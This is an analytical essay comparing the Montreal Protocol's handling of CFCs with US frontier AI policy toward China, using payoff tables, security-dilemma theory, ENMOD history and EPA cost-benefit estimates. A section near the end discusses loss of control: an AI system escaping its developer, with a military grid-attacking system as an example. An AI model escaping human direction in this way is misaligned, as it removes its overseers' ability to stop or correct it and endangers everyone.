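# Danger from a technology itself and danger from a rival state that holds it: ozone policy and AI policy compared

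## Ozone policy and AI policy in outline

A government may fear a technology because it would do harm whoever held it, including to the government's own country, or because a particular rival holds it or holds more of it. Ozone policy treated a family of industrial gases, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), as dangerous in themselves. CFCs thinned the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light, over the countries that made them as well as over everyone else, and from 1987 governments agreed first to cut them and then to phase them out. Much of the United States' national-security policy on artificial intelligence (AI) starts instead from the fear that China, a rival, will have the strongest systems first. Washington has responded by trying to build faster and by keeping advanced computer chips out of Chinese hands.

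### CFCs and the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. About 90 per cent of it is in the stratosphere, which begins some ten kilometres up, where it absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation from the Sun. According to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), thinning of the ozone layer causes more skin cancers and cataracts, weakens people's immune systems, and harms crops and wild ecosystems.

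*The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), a case study from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, begins in 1928, when chemists invented CFCs to replace hazardous household refrigerants. By the middle of the century, manufacturers were putting them into air conditioners, plastics and hair spray. The United States came to account for about a third of world production and consumption. CFCs were appealing largely because they react with very little, but this also makes them a threat to ozone, because they do not break down near the ground and rain does not wash them out.

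So they accumulate. According to NOAA's *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion*, winds spread the gases through the whole of the lower atmosphere, and natural air motions then carry them slowly up into the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light breaks the molecules apart, and some of the chlorine ends up in forms that attack ozone. In the simplest cycle a chlorine atom (Cl) goes through two reactions:

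Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up to a free oxygen atom, and comes out unchanged. NOAA estimates that one chlorine atom can therefore destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it reacts with another gas, and many thousands over its whole time in the stratosphere. The process runs much faster over the poles, where reactions on the particles of high clouds turn stored chlorine into its reactive form during the cold winter. Once sunlight returns, the loss can reach 2 to 3 per cent of the ozone a day.

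CFCs last so long that emissions from any country thin the ozone layer worldwide. A gas's atmospheric lifetime is the time in which about 63 per cent of it disappears, which is 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, the most abundant CFC. Air mixes around the globe in a small fraction of that time, so gas that leaks from a refrigerator in Ohio also reaches the air over Australia. The damage varies with latitude, regardless of who released the gas. NOAA reports that since 2010 ozone has been 4 to 7 per cent below its 1964–1980 average at the middle latitudes of the southern hemisphere, 2 to 5 per cent below at those of the northern, and at most 2 per cent below in the tropics. The worst loss occurs each spring over Antarctica, where hardly anyone has ever used CFCs.

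### From Vienna to a phase-out that every country joined

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified the threat CFCs pose to the ozone layer in 1974, and the UN Environment Programme had a World Plan of Action on the Ozone Layer by 1977. A June 2026 blog post by Florian Jehn, which draws on a 2019 history by Albrecht and Parker, lists Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States among the countries that regulated CFCs before there was a treaty, under pressure from their own citizens. Japan, France, Italy, Britain and the Soviet Union, all major producers, opposed regulation. A UN working group began drafting a convention in 1982, but its members could not agree on substance and settled for a framework treaty.

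The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its twenty-six signatories to research, exchange of information and further negotiation, but not to cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. In the same year British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which was far larger than expected. Negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force in 1989. Its first targets were modest, and governments tightened them as the evidence grew stronger and substitutes came on the market.

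| Year | Agreement | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research and exchange of information; no cuts |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Halve CFC production and consumption by 1998; freeze halons (bromine gases for fighting fires) |
| 1990 | London Amendment | End the most damaging substances by 2000 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones |
| 1992 | Copenhagen Amendment | Bring the CFC date for developed countries forward to 1996; start limits on HCFCs, the milder first substitutes |
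| 2007 | Montreal Adjustment | End nearly all HCFC production by 2020 in developed countries and by 2030 in developing ones |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Phase down HFCs, later substitutes that spare ozone but warm the climate |

Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries phased out ozone-depleting chemicals first and paid into a fund that helped developing countries do the same. Members also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with states that had not joined. In 2009 the Protocol became the first environmental treaty that every country had ratified, and it now has 198 parties. It banned CFC production in developed countries from January 1996 and in developing countries from January 2010, with small exemptions. Human emissions of ozone-depleting substances fell by almost 80 per cent between 1987 and 2022, according to NOAA.

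Compliance has been very good, though not perfect. From 2012 to 2018 the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell more slowly than it should have, and scientists reported in 2018 that somebody must be emitting it. The Stimson Center recounts that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaigning organisation, traced the gas to illegal production and use in China. China took action against the violators, and by 2019 and 2020 emissions had dropped enough to suggest that most of this production had ended.

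The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs already released remain in the atmosphere. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the expected dates of return to 1980 levels as about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The size of the Antarctic hole still varies from year to year. According to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), that year's hole was the largest in a decade because of an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 level.

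### Frontier AI and the race with China

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, answer questions about biology, translate and plan. Developers build one by training a very large neural network on huge amounts of text, code and other data, using tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Few organisations can afford this, and most of those that can are in two countries. The United States has OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, deep capital markets, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips. China has firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, a large supply of engineers, a big home market and a government that backs the industry. Britain, France and Canada have excellent researchers but lack the same combination of money, chips and data centres.

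Over several years, American officials came to describe AI development as a race. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The US Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence the next year, and in its final report of 2021 the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, argued that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Export controls of this kind are denial measures, which keep a technology from a rival without limiting one's own use of it. In July 2025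 the White House titled its AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*.

### Why states fail to hold back when holding back would suit them all

Economists have an old explanation for pollution: the producer does harm to others and does not pay for it. Suppose there are ten countries, and a year's output of some gas is worth 3 to the country that makes it but does damage of 1 to each of the ten. The maker gains 3, suffers 1, and is ahead by 2, so it goes on producing. The other nine lose 9 between them. If all ten reason this way, each gains 3 and suffers 10, and everyone ends up at −7, when all could have had 0 by stopping. Jehn describes the temptation over CFCs in much these terms: each country would like the others to stop while it carries on. Until Montreal, he adds, many economists thought that states could not solve a problem of this sort between them. (The figures here are invented, and the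 real costs and benefits differed from country to country.)

The outcome at −7 is very bad but stable, because a country that stopped by itself would give up 3 and save itself only 1. Game theorists call an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.

A small table can show the same structure for two states, A and B. Each state can restrain itself or build. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

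| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by restraining. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by restraining. A therefore does better by building whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both build and get 2, when they would each have got 3 if both had restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises do not help, since each side does best to break its promise even if it is certain the other will keep its own.

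Now swap two of the payoffs, so that mutual restraint is worth 4 and building alone is worth 3.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best to restrain if B restrains, but still does best to build if B builds. There are two stable outcomes, one good and one bad, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will restrain. Restraint then brings A 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and building brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint has the higher average payoff when *p* is above one half. This game is also called a trust game, an assurance game or a stag hunt. Inspections can be enough to bring about cooperation in it, because neither state wants to cheat and each needs only to know that the other is not cheating. In the prisoner's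 dilemma, building has the higher average payoff at every value of *p*.

A treaty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. In the first table, a penalty of 2 for building while the other state restrains would reduce the payoff from building alone from 4 to 2. Joint restraint, which gives each state 3, would then be stable. According to Jehn, the trade restrictions of the Montreal Protocol worked along these lines. A country that stayed out lost its supply of the chemicals and its access to members' markets, and the loss grew as more producers joined. Uncertainty can have the opposite effect and turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Drawing on the economist Scott Barrett, Jehn argues that climate negotiations would have two stable outcomes if everybody knew exactly how much pollution the planet could bear. Because nobody knows, each country assumes the most generous limit,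 and the talks come to resemble a prisoner's dilemma.

States that arm against each other also face a problem that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). When one state acts to feel safer, another feels less safe and responds in kind. For example, a country might buy missiles only to deter an invasion. Its neighbour cannot see that intention, so it buys missiles too, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both have spent heavily and neither is safer, even if neither wanted a conflict. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. It eases when defence is easier than attack, or when a state can arm in a way that others recognise as defensive.

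No government in 1987 wanted more CFCs because the Soviet Union had plenty. American officials do want more AI because China is building it, and Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States. The cases also differ in that chemical companies found substitutes for CFCs and scientists could measure the damage, while nobody has a substitute for frontier AI and experts still dispute its gravest dangers. So whether the danger comes from the technology itself or from a rival that holds it may not fully explain why governments restricted CFCs and are accelerating AI.

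## What it means for a danger to lie in a technology or in a rival

To tell whether a danger lies in a technology or in a rival, it helps to ask what does the harm, who controls it, and whom it harms. With CFCs, chlorine from the gas does the harm. Manufacturers, repairmen and people with spray cans control the gas until it escapes. It then spreads worldwide, so it harms everyone under the ozone layer, including them, no matter who held it.

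Who is in danger from a tank depends largely on who controls it. Its gun does the harm, but the army that owns it decides whom to attack. Americans have little to fear from an American tank but might have much to fear from a Russian one of the same design.

A threat lies in a technology when the danger comes from the technology itself and would remain whoever held it, including oneself. A threat lies in a rival when the danger arises because a particular adversary holds the technology, or holds more of it or a better version. American officials who fear Chinese AI, for example, know that their own country has plenty of AI but worry that China's will be better.

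### Two tests

The vanished-rival test is whether the danger would remain if the rival disappeared, along with its army, laboratories and factories, and everything else stayed the same. The sole-holder test is whether the danger would remain if the rival still existed but only one's own country held the technology.

CFCs stay dangerous under both tests, while the threat from a rival's tanks disappears under both. If the Soviet Union had vanished in 1987, American refrigerators would still have leaked gas that thinned the ozone over America. If only the United States had made CFCs, less gas would have escaped, but Americans would still have had thinner ozone and more skin cancer. So a danger can shrink under a test without disappearing, and many cases are a matter of degree.

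One test is not enough to show where a danger lies. For example, people may fear that someone will use an AI model to help make a pathogen. A terrorist group or some third state could still do this if China vanished, but not if only the US government had the model and guarded it well. The danger here lies in the technology's spread to other people, whoever they are.

The tests can also disagree the other way round. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a scenario in which a country comes close to building a transformative AI system, and other states might have an incentive to strike its data centres before it gains an advantage they could never overcome. The danger to the leading country would end if its rivals vanished, but it remains, and is probably greatest, when that country alone has the technology. The danger comes from the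 rivalry, as in a security dilemma.

| | Ends if only one's own state holds the technology | Remains if only one's own state holds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ends if the rival vanishes** | A rival with better-armed forces (threat located in a rival) | A rival's strike to stop one's own state from pulling ahead |
| **Remains if the rival vanishes** | A terrorist group with an engineered pathogen | Ozone loss from CFCs (threat located in the technology) |

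Most arguments about AI policy concern the top-left and bottom-right cells, but a government that thinks about a single rival can easily mistake one of the other two cells for the top-left one. For instance, it might treat the risk of terrorism as a reason to stay ahead of China, although a lead over China does not by itself keep a model out of a terrorist's hands.

### Accidents, risks and the survival of humanity

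People who write about AI often sort its dangers into accidents and deliberate misuse, which is different from asking whether a danger lies in the technology or in a rival. During the Cold War, Americans had reason to fear that a Soviet officer would launch a missile by mistake. That would have been an accident, but the danger lay in the rival, because it would have ended if the Soviet Union had vanished or if no other country had had the missiles. A disgruntled scientist in a government's own laboratory might deliberately release a contagious germ. That would be misuse, but the danger lies in the technology, because the release could still happen if the rival vanished or if no other country had the germ. The damage from CFCs was a side effect of people using them for half a century just as the makers intended, so it was neither an accident nor misuse.

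Security scholars also distinguish threats from risks. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, explain that a threat implies a direct chain of causes leading to harm, while a risk has more to do with conditions that make future harm possible. In this sense, an army massing at the border is a threat and a badly maintained flood barrier is a risk.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied a version of this distinction to AI. They analysed twenty-five American official, expert and press texts using securitization theory, which studies how speakers present an issue as a matter of survival. They found two ways of speaking in the government texts. The one they call threat-based identifies a clear antagonist, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. The one they call risk-based describes future scenarios with diffuse dangers that have many sources and often no defined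 enemy. It calls for continuing management through regulation, monitoring, safety margins and institutions better able to cope.

A comparison of two official documents shows the difference. A report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentions China 696 times. When passages in each text were marked by theme, militarization accounted for 10.7 per cent of the markings in the commission's report and regulation for 3.3 per cent. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization accounted for 1.6 per cent and regulation for 20.3 per cent. The order also deals with security, including biotechnology, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, but it mostly treats these as hazards that agencies should manage.

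The threat-based way of speaking often goes with a danger in a rival, and the risk-based way with a danger in the technology, because a speaker who has a concrete adversary in mind will naturally talk about threats. But a defence ministry that stockpiles ammunition in case relations with a neighbour turn sour in twenty years is managing a risk, and that risk lies in a rival. A danger without a named enemy does not necessarily lie in the technology either. Many of the hazards in Biden's order involve hostile people, such as hackers, whose nationality nobody can give in advance, and those belong in the table's bottom-left cell.

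A danger that lies in a technology can also be presented as a threat. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat-based, despite the word "risk", because it concerns extinction and calls for urgent action beyond ordinary risk management. On their account threat-based speech needs a clear antagonist, but the statement names no adversary, and the only candidate is AI itself.

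The statement also differs from the commission's report in whose survival is at stake. Most of the scientific and technical texts in the study present humanity as the thing to protect, which is called macrosecuritization, while many of the official ones present the United States that way. Who is threatened is a separate question from where the danger lies. A badly designed nuclear reactor threatens the country that built it, even if that country has no rivals, but it doesn't threaten humanity. A speaker can also place the danger in a rival while claiming to defend much more than one country. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, does roughly this. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read it as a defence of the "free world", with the United States as its representative and China as the main threat.

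Hobson and Corry go further and doubt that anyone can speak for humanity without bringing in the interests of some part of it. They fear that powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's, and note that governments have justified much violence in the name of humanity and civilisation. A government's mention of humanity is therefore weak evidence of where it thinks the danger lies, and the two tests are a better guide.

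### Threats without an enemy

The question of whether a danger needs an enemy to count as a security threat predates the debate about AI. At the end of the Cold War, several American writers proposed widening the idea of national security to include environmental damage. Jessica Tuchman Mathews did so in *Redefining Security*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1989. Senator Al Gore called for a "strategic environment initiative", and Congress adopted a proposal by Senator Sam Nunn to spend $200 million on using military facilities for environmental monitoring and research.

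The political scientist Daniel Deudney argued against treating environmental harm as a matter of national security in *The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security*, which the journal *Millennium* published in 1990, and in a shorter version for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the next year. National security, as he uses the term, is about organised violence, and he gives four reasons why environmental harm is too unlike violence for the link to be useful.

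He first argues about the kind of threat. Disease, ageing and accidents kill people all the time, yet nobody calls them threats to national security, and the term becomes useless for analysis if it covers everything that reduces human well-being. He then argues about scope. Few environmental problems afflict just one nation, and he thinks it misleading even to call most of them international, because the people who cause the damage and those who suffer from it often live in the same country.

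Another difference is that governments prepare for war on purpose, with fairly definite aims, while pollution is mostly a side effect of people doing other things. Finally, protecting people from violence and protecting the environment call for different organisations. Armies are secretive, hierarchical and centralised, and they train specialists to kill and destroy. Cleaning up the environment involves nearly everybody, because it means changing how people build houses, farm, treat waste and design factories.

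The last of these points applies less well to CFCs than to farming or land use, because the gases came from chemical factories, where governments could control them. It applies even less well to frontier AI, because few organisations can build it and some of their work is secret. The points about scope and intention apply almost perfectly to ozone.

Deudney also addressed the argument that the language of security at least makes people act. He accepted that it creates urgency and a willingness to make sacrifices, but he doubted that these would last, because people expect a crisis to end. He thought crash programmes tend to be bad, citing the synthetic-fuel scheme that came out of the energy crisis of the 1970s. His main objection is that national feeling depends on a contrast between "us" and "them", whereas in environmental matters the enemy is "we". If Americans came to see pollution as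 a national security threat, he argued, they might resent deforestation in Brazil more than centuries of deforestation in North America, which would make international agreements harder to reach. Talking about a danger differently can therefore lead people to see it in a rival rather than in the technology, even though the physical problem has not changed.

Deudney considered the case of a large polluter that refuses to join an ozone agreement. Other countries might try to force it to cooperate, but he doubted that they would use armed force, because any state industrialised enough to matter would be a poor target. The Montreal Protocol instead puts pressure on outsiders through trade restrictions. Even when one country is responsible for the damage, the danger is unlike that from a rival's tanks, because the damage also harms that country. The CFC-11 that Chinese factories made illegally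 in the 2010s thinned the ozone over China as well.

Some critics of the security label disagreed with Deudney about ozone. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* summarises a 1995 article on the same debate by Marc Levy, who taught international affairs at Princeton. He thought acid rain ranked far down any list of threats to national security, since trees and sports fishing are not vital interests, but that ozone depletion and catastrophic global warming came closest to being direct threats to the United States. For Levy, then, a severe enough danger could come close to being a security threat even without an enemy.

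He nevertheless agreed with Deudney that ozone loss should not be called a security threat, because the label would change neither the analysis nor the remedy and might draw attention to the cost of acting. He suggested that the American response in the late 1980s may have worked so well partly because people saw ozone loss as a straightforward problem of public health and hazardous chemicals. This is a conjecture about a single case, but it matters because it concerns the most successful environmental treaty.

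Richard Matthew, a political scientist at the University of California, Irvine, defended the link more directly in *In Defense of Environment and Security Research* (2002). He argued that critics had judged a large field by its weakest and best-known claims. He wrote that the link had brought new people into environmental debates and had been "a conceptual and political boon for the environmental movement". If so, Deudney was wrong to expect the link to be self-defeating.

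Matthew's account does show that the security label got the attention of powerful people. In 1994 the journalist Robert Kaplan argued in *The Atlantic Monthly* that environmental damage, population change, crowded cities and cheap weapons were producing chronic violence in West Africa, and that even rich countries were not safe from it. A senior State Department official had a copy sent to every American embassy. But the episode also supports Deudney's warning, because Kaplan's readers in Washington learned to worry about disorder in poor countries, a danger that comes from other people, and hardly about their own country's pollution.

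### The ozone layer as a weapon

Deudney claimed that nobody sets out to harm the environment, except that armed forces might alter it on purpose. In *How To Wreck The Environment* (1968), Gordon MacDonald, a geophysicist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a member of President Lyndon Johnson's Science Advisory Committee, had already surveyed ways in which states might one day use nature as a weapon against each other. He wrote that it might be possible to create a temporary "hole" in the ozone layer "over a target area" by physical or chemical means, such as breaking up ozone molecules with ultraviolet light of a particular wavelength. He warned that the Sun's full ultraviolet radiation would kill all life that could not take shelter, including crops and herds.

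In 1975, a year after Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs, the atmospheric scientist Michael McElroy described the gases to a federal task force as both a pollutant and a possible weapon. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said that fluorocarbons from spray cans and refrigerators had already reduced the ozone layer by about 1 per cent, and he estimated that this had caused 2 per cent more skin cancer. He also warned that a country could deliberately release the gases over a particular area to "destroy a critical food crop", and that no national or international rule forbade it.

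The gas is the same in both of McElroy's warnings, and so is its effect on ozone. With spray cans, nobody chooses a victim and everyone suffers. With the crop, a government picks a target away from its own fields. For an American who feared a Soviet attack of this kind, the danger would have ended if the Soviet Union had vanished or if only the United States had known how to do it. Changing only the intention and the place of release moves the danger from the technology to the rival.

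The weapon works this way only if the hole stays over the target, and MacDonald's chapter gives reasons to doubt that it would. In discussing a different scheme, to cool or warm the Earth by releasing material high in the atmosphere, he observed that winds would quickly disperse the material, so any military use would probably have to rely on global effects. Winds would presumably blow an ozone hole away too, or fill it in. The polar vortex holds the Antarctic hole in place each spring, but no such ring of winds surrounds a wheat belt. A weapon that relied on long-lived CFCs would be even less likely to stay local, because the gases would eventually thin the attacker's own ozone too, even if the attacker meant to harm only its enemy.

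Governments took the idea seriously enough to deal with it in a treaty. Between 1967 and 1972, American forces spent $21.6 million seeding clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to cause floods and landslides on the supply route. Worldview's *Environmental War* (1975) reports that the Soviet ambassador, Yakov Malik, then gave the UN General Assembly a list of worse possibilities, including holes in the ozone layer. In August 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a convention. *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, the UN disarmament office's history, records that the General Assembly approved the final text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. The Environmental Modification Convention, or ENMOD, opened for signature in 1977 and came into force in 1978. It now has 78 parties.

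*Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1977), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, places the danger in the hostile use of a technique. Members undertake not to make "military or any other hostile use" of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes, if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe and serve to injure another member. The negotiators took "widespread" to mean an area of several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months, or about a season. Their list of example effects includes "changes in the state of the ozone layer", and they agreed that causing any of the listed effects to injure another member would break the ban.

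ENMOD permits peaceful uses and their side effects. In 1978 a member could let any amount of CFC leak from its refrigerators, thin the ozone over all the other members and still comply. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs by tonnage, regardless of why a country made them or whom it hoped to hurt. ENMOD therefore covers damage to the ozone layer only as a hostile act by one state against another, while the Montreal Protocol treats it as a common hazard to which every state contributes.

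ENMOD also doesn't fit a simple rule that a danger in a rival leads to a race. The United States and the Soviet Union feared each other's use of these techniques but agreed to restrict them jointly, probably in part because they gave up little. MacDonald thought environmental weapons were highly unlikely to be attractive in a direct military confrontation in the near future, since states already had very effective means of destruction. Opponents of environmental warfare argued that its effects were uncontrollable and could reach neutral neighbours. Two rivals can ban a weapon without much trust in each other when it offers little advantage and its effects may spread back to its owner, but frontier AI offers its owner a much greater advantage.

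### Nuclear weapons and an AI that escapes its developer

A nuclear weapon at first seems like a tank, since the blast kills the people at the target and a state fears the warheads pointed at it. The United States had no reason to fear a nuclear attack from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had the bomb. Britain has had nuclear weapons since 1952, and a British warhead could destroy Chicago as thoroughly as a Russian one of the same power, yet the United States makes no plans to defend itself against a British attack. American officials fear Russian warheads more because of what they believe about Russian intentions.

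Some of the harm nevertheless reaches the side that attacks. A nuclear fireball produces nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War* cites an estimate by the US National Academy of Sciences that a nuclear war could reduce ozone in the northern hemisphere by 30 to 70 per cent. The United States and Russia are both in the northern hemisphere, so either could win a war without being hit by a single warhead and still find its own crops and people exposed. (Fallout from tests has a similar effect on a smaller scale: it reaches the testing state's own citizens.)

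American officials disagreed about how much ozone loss from a nuclear war would matter. Environmental Law Reporter (1975) describes a warning by Fred Iklé, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that the loss could disrupt the food chains on which people depend. The Defense Department replied that a war might reduce ozone by 50 to 75 per cent, but that there was no proof this would endanger life on Earth, a position *The New York Times* called preposterous. Both sides accepted that the loss could be huge, but someone who sided with the Defense Department about the harm could go on treating nuclear weapons as a danger that lay almost entirely in the Soviet Union.

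Nuclear weapons also differ from CFCs in that they damage the ozone layer only when fired in large numbers, whereas CFCs did so through ordinary use. The result of the sole-holder test for nuclear weapons therefore depends on whether they are fired. A state that alone held them would have little to fear while they stayed in their silos, apart from accidents and theft, but a good deal to fear if it fired most of them.

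Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and that people cannot reliably stop or correct it. A system that escapes its developer does the harm itself. Nobody controls it, just as nobody controls CFCs once they have left the spray can, and its victims could include the developer, its home country and its rivals. If the system was American, the danger would remain even if China vanished or only the United States had frontier AI, so it belongs in the same cell of the table as ozone loss.

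That conclusion assumes that an escaped system would harm everyone about equally, which is not certain. If a military agency trained a system to break into a rival's power grid and then lost control of it, the system might keep attacking that grid, and most of the harm would still fall on the rival. Whether an escaped AI would do widespread harm, as ozone-depleting gases do, or mainly harm its original target depends on what its developers trained it to do and how far it could spread, and there is little experience to go on.

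Beliefs about who is careful matter as well. Let *L* be the harm one's own country would suffer if an AI system escaped, *e* the chance of an escape at home and *e′* the chance of one in the rival's laboratories. Let *p* be the chance that the rival deliberately uses its AI against one's own country, and *H* the harm from that. Then the expected harm from each holder is:

One's own AI: *e* × *L*

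The rival's AI: *e′* × *L* + *p* × *H*

With invented figures of 100 for *L*, 50 for *H* and one in ten for *p*, an official who thinks that both countries have a 5 per cent chance of losing control expects harm of 5 from the AI at home and 10 from the rival's. Half of the danger from the rival's AI would be there whoever held it. Another official thinks that the chance of losing control is 1 per cent at home and 20 per cent in the rival's laboratories. She expects harm of 1 from her own country's AI and 25 from the rival's, and will probably conclude that the rival is the problem. The two officials agree about what an escaped AI could do, and she attributes more of the danger to the rival only because she thinks it is less careful than her own country.

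Outsiders may also be unable to tell an escape from an attack. MacDonald expected that states could wage environmental war in secret, because the victims would blame a drought on nature. In 1975 *Worldview* raised the opposite possibility, that a frightened government might mistake any unusual weather for an enemy attack. Governments could make both mistakes about AI systems. A government that found a foreign system in its electricity network would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether somebody had sent it deliberately or it had escaped, and the developer's government would say it had escaped whether or not that was true.

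## Ozone: why a danger shared by all favoured joint limits

A country that endangers itself by using a technology has a reason to stop even if no other country stops. The strength of that reason depends on how much of the harm falls at home and how much it costs to give the technology up. The US government estimated both in dollars for CFCs.

### What American CFCs cost Americans

The fullest estimate is in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which compared several ways of limiting CFCs and halons with doing nothing. The agency assumed that without controls the use of these gases would grow until 2050 and then level off, and that at least half of the ozone layer would be gone by the end of the twenty-first century. Among Americans born before 2075, it expected nearly 178 million extra cases of the more common kinds of skin cancer, 890,000 extra melanomas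 and about 3.7 million extra deaths. It valued each death avoided at $3 million and each non-fatal cancer at the cost of treating it. To estimate the cost of controls, engineers worked out how manufacturers could make each product without the gases, and counted new equipment, retooling and research as well as materials and labour. The agency discounted future costs and benefits by 2 per cent a year.

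*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), an article comparing the ozone and climate treaties, gives the ozone losses for these cases, taken from a book by the economist Scott Barrett. The money figures are for the United States only, in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefit | Cost | Net benefit | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody limits CFCs | – | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
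| Only the United States applies the Montreal limits | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 | 10.4% | 49% |
| Most countries apply them | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

By acting alone, the United States would have got back about $65 for every dollar it spent. This would hardly have changed the ozone layer in 2100, so most of the gain must have come from delaying the loss of ozone, which would have left Americans alive in the middle of the century with more ozone above them.

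The EPA published these figures eleven months after the United States signed the Montreal Protocol, so they cannot have persuaded anyone to sign it. But the Reagan administration had similar figures while it was still deciding. In the spring of 1987 the White House budget office was sceptical of strict controls and the EPA favoured them. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, a memorandum from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, asked for a paragraph on costs and benefits in the papers then circulating. To set a lower bound on the benefits, he used an estimate that a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut would avoid about 992,900 deaths. The Council's study found that the deaths avoided were worth far more than the controls would cost, using either the industry's cost estimate or the EPA's. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, whose book *Ozone Diplomacy* Sunstein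 quotes, called it a major break.

Estimates that run to 2075 and beyond are easy to doubt, and they depend most on the discount rate. When EPA economists raised it from 2 to 6 per cent, the cancer deaths avoided under the treaty were still worth about twelve times the cost. If the benefit of acting alone shrank in the same proportion, it would still have been four to five times the cost. In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, a critique for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington group that opposes much environmental regulation, Lieberman argues that the threat was far less serious and imminent than people had claimed and that the treaty's costs have been substantial. He may be right that the benefits were smaller than forecast. But for the American decision to have been a mistake on its own terms, the agency would have had to overstate the benefit of acting alone, or understate the cost, more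 than sixtyfold.

### The ozone game

A country is tempted to make a gas that is worth 3 to it and does it damage of only 1. CFCs, by contrast, were worth about $21 billion to the United States and did it $1,373 billion in damage. The table below treats the rest of the world as a single country, which makes this a game between two players. Each cell gives the net gain to the United States in billions of dollars, compared with a world in which nobody limits CFCs.

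| | The others limit CFCs | The others do not |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States limits CFCs** | 3,554 | 1,352 |
| **The United States does not** | 2,202 | 0 |

The United States is better off by 1,352 if it limits CFCs, whatever the others do.

Three of the four figures are the EPA's. The agency had no case in which other countries limited CFCs and the United States stayed out, so the fourth, 2,202, rests on the assumption that the benefits simply add up (3,575 less 1,373). The exact figure matters little, because staying out would have been the better choice only if uncontrolled American CFCs did Americans less than 21 of damage while everybody else was cutting back. EPA economists did estimate what would happen if the United States went further than the treaty and cut its use by 80 per cent while others stopped at 50. The extra cut would have brought a benefit of 14 for a cost of 3.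 A country with no controls, whose use kept growing until 2050, would have released many times more gas than that extra cut would have prevented, so the damage would very probably have been well above 21.

To put the same reasoning in symbols, let *c* be a country's cost of giving up the gas, *b* the harm its own emissions do at home, and *d* the harm it suffers from the other country's emissions.

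| | The other country restrains itself | The other country emits |
|---|---|---|
| **Loss from restraint** | *c* | *c* + *d* |
| **Loss from emitting** | *b* | *b* + *d* |

In both columns, restraint is better whenever *b* is greater than *c*. The other country's emissions add *d* to both losses, so *d* cancels out.

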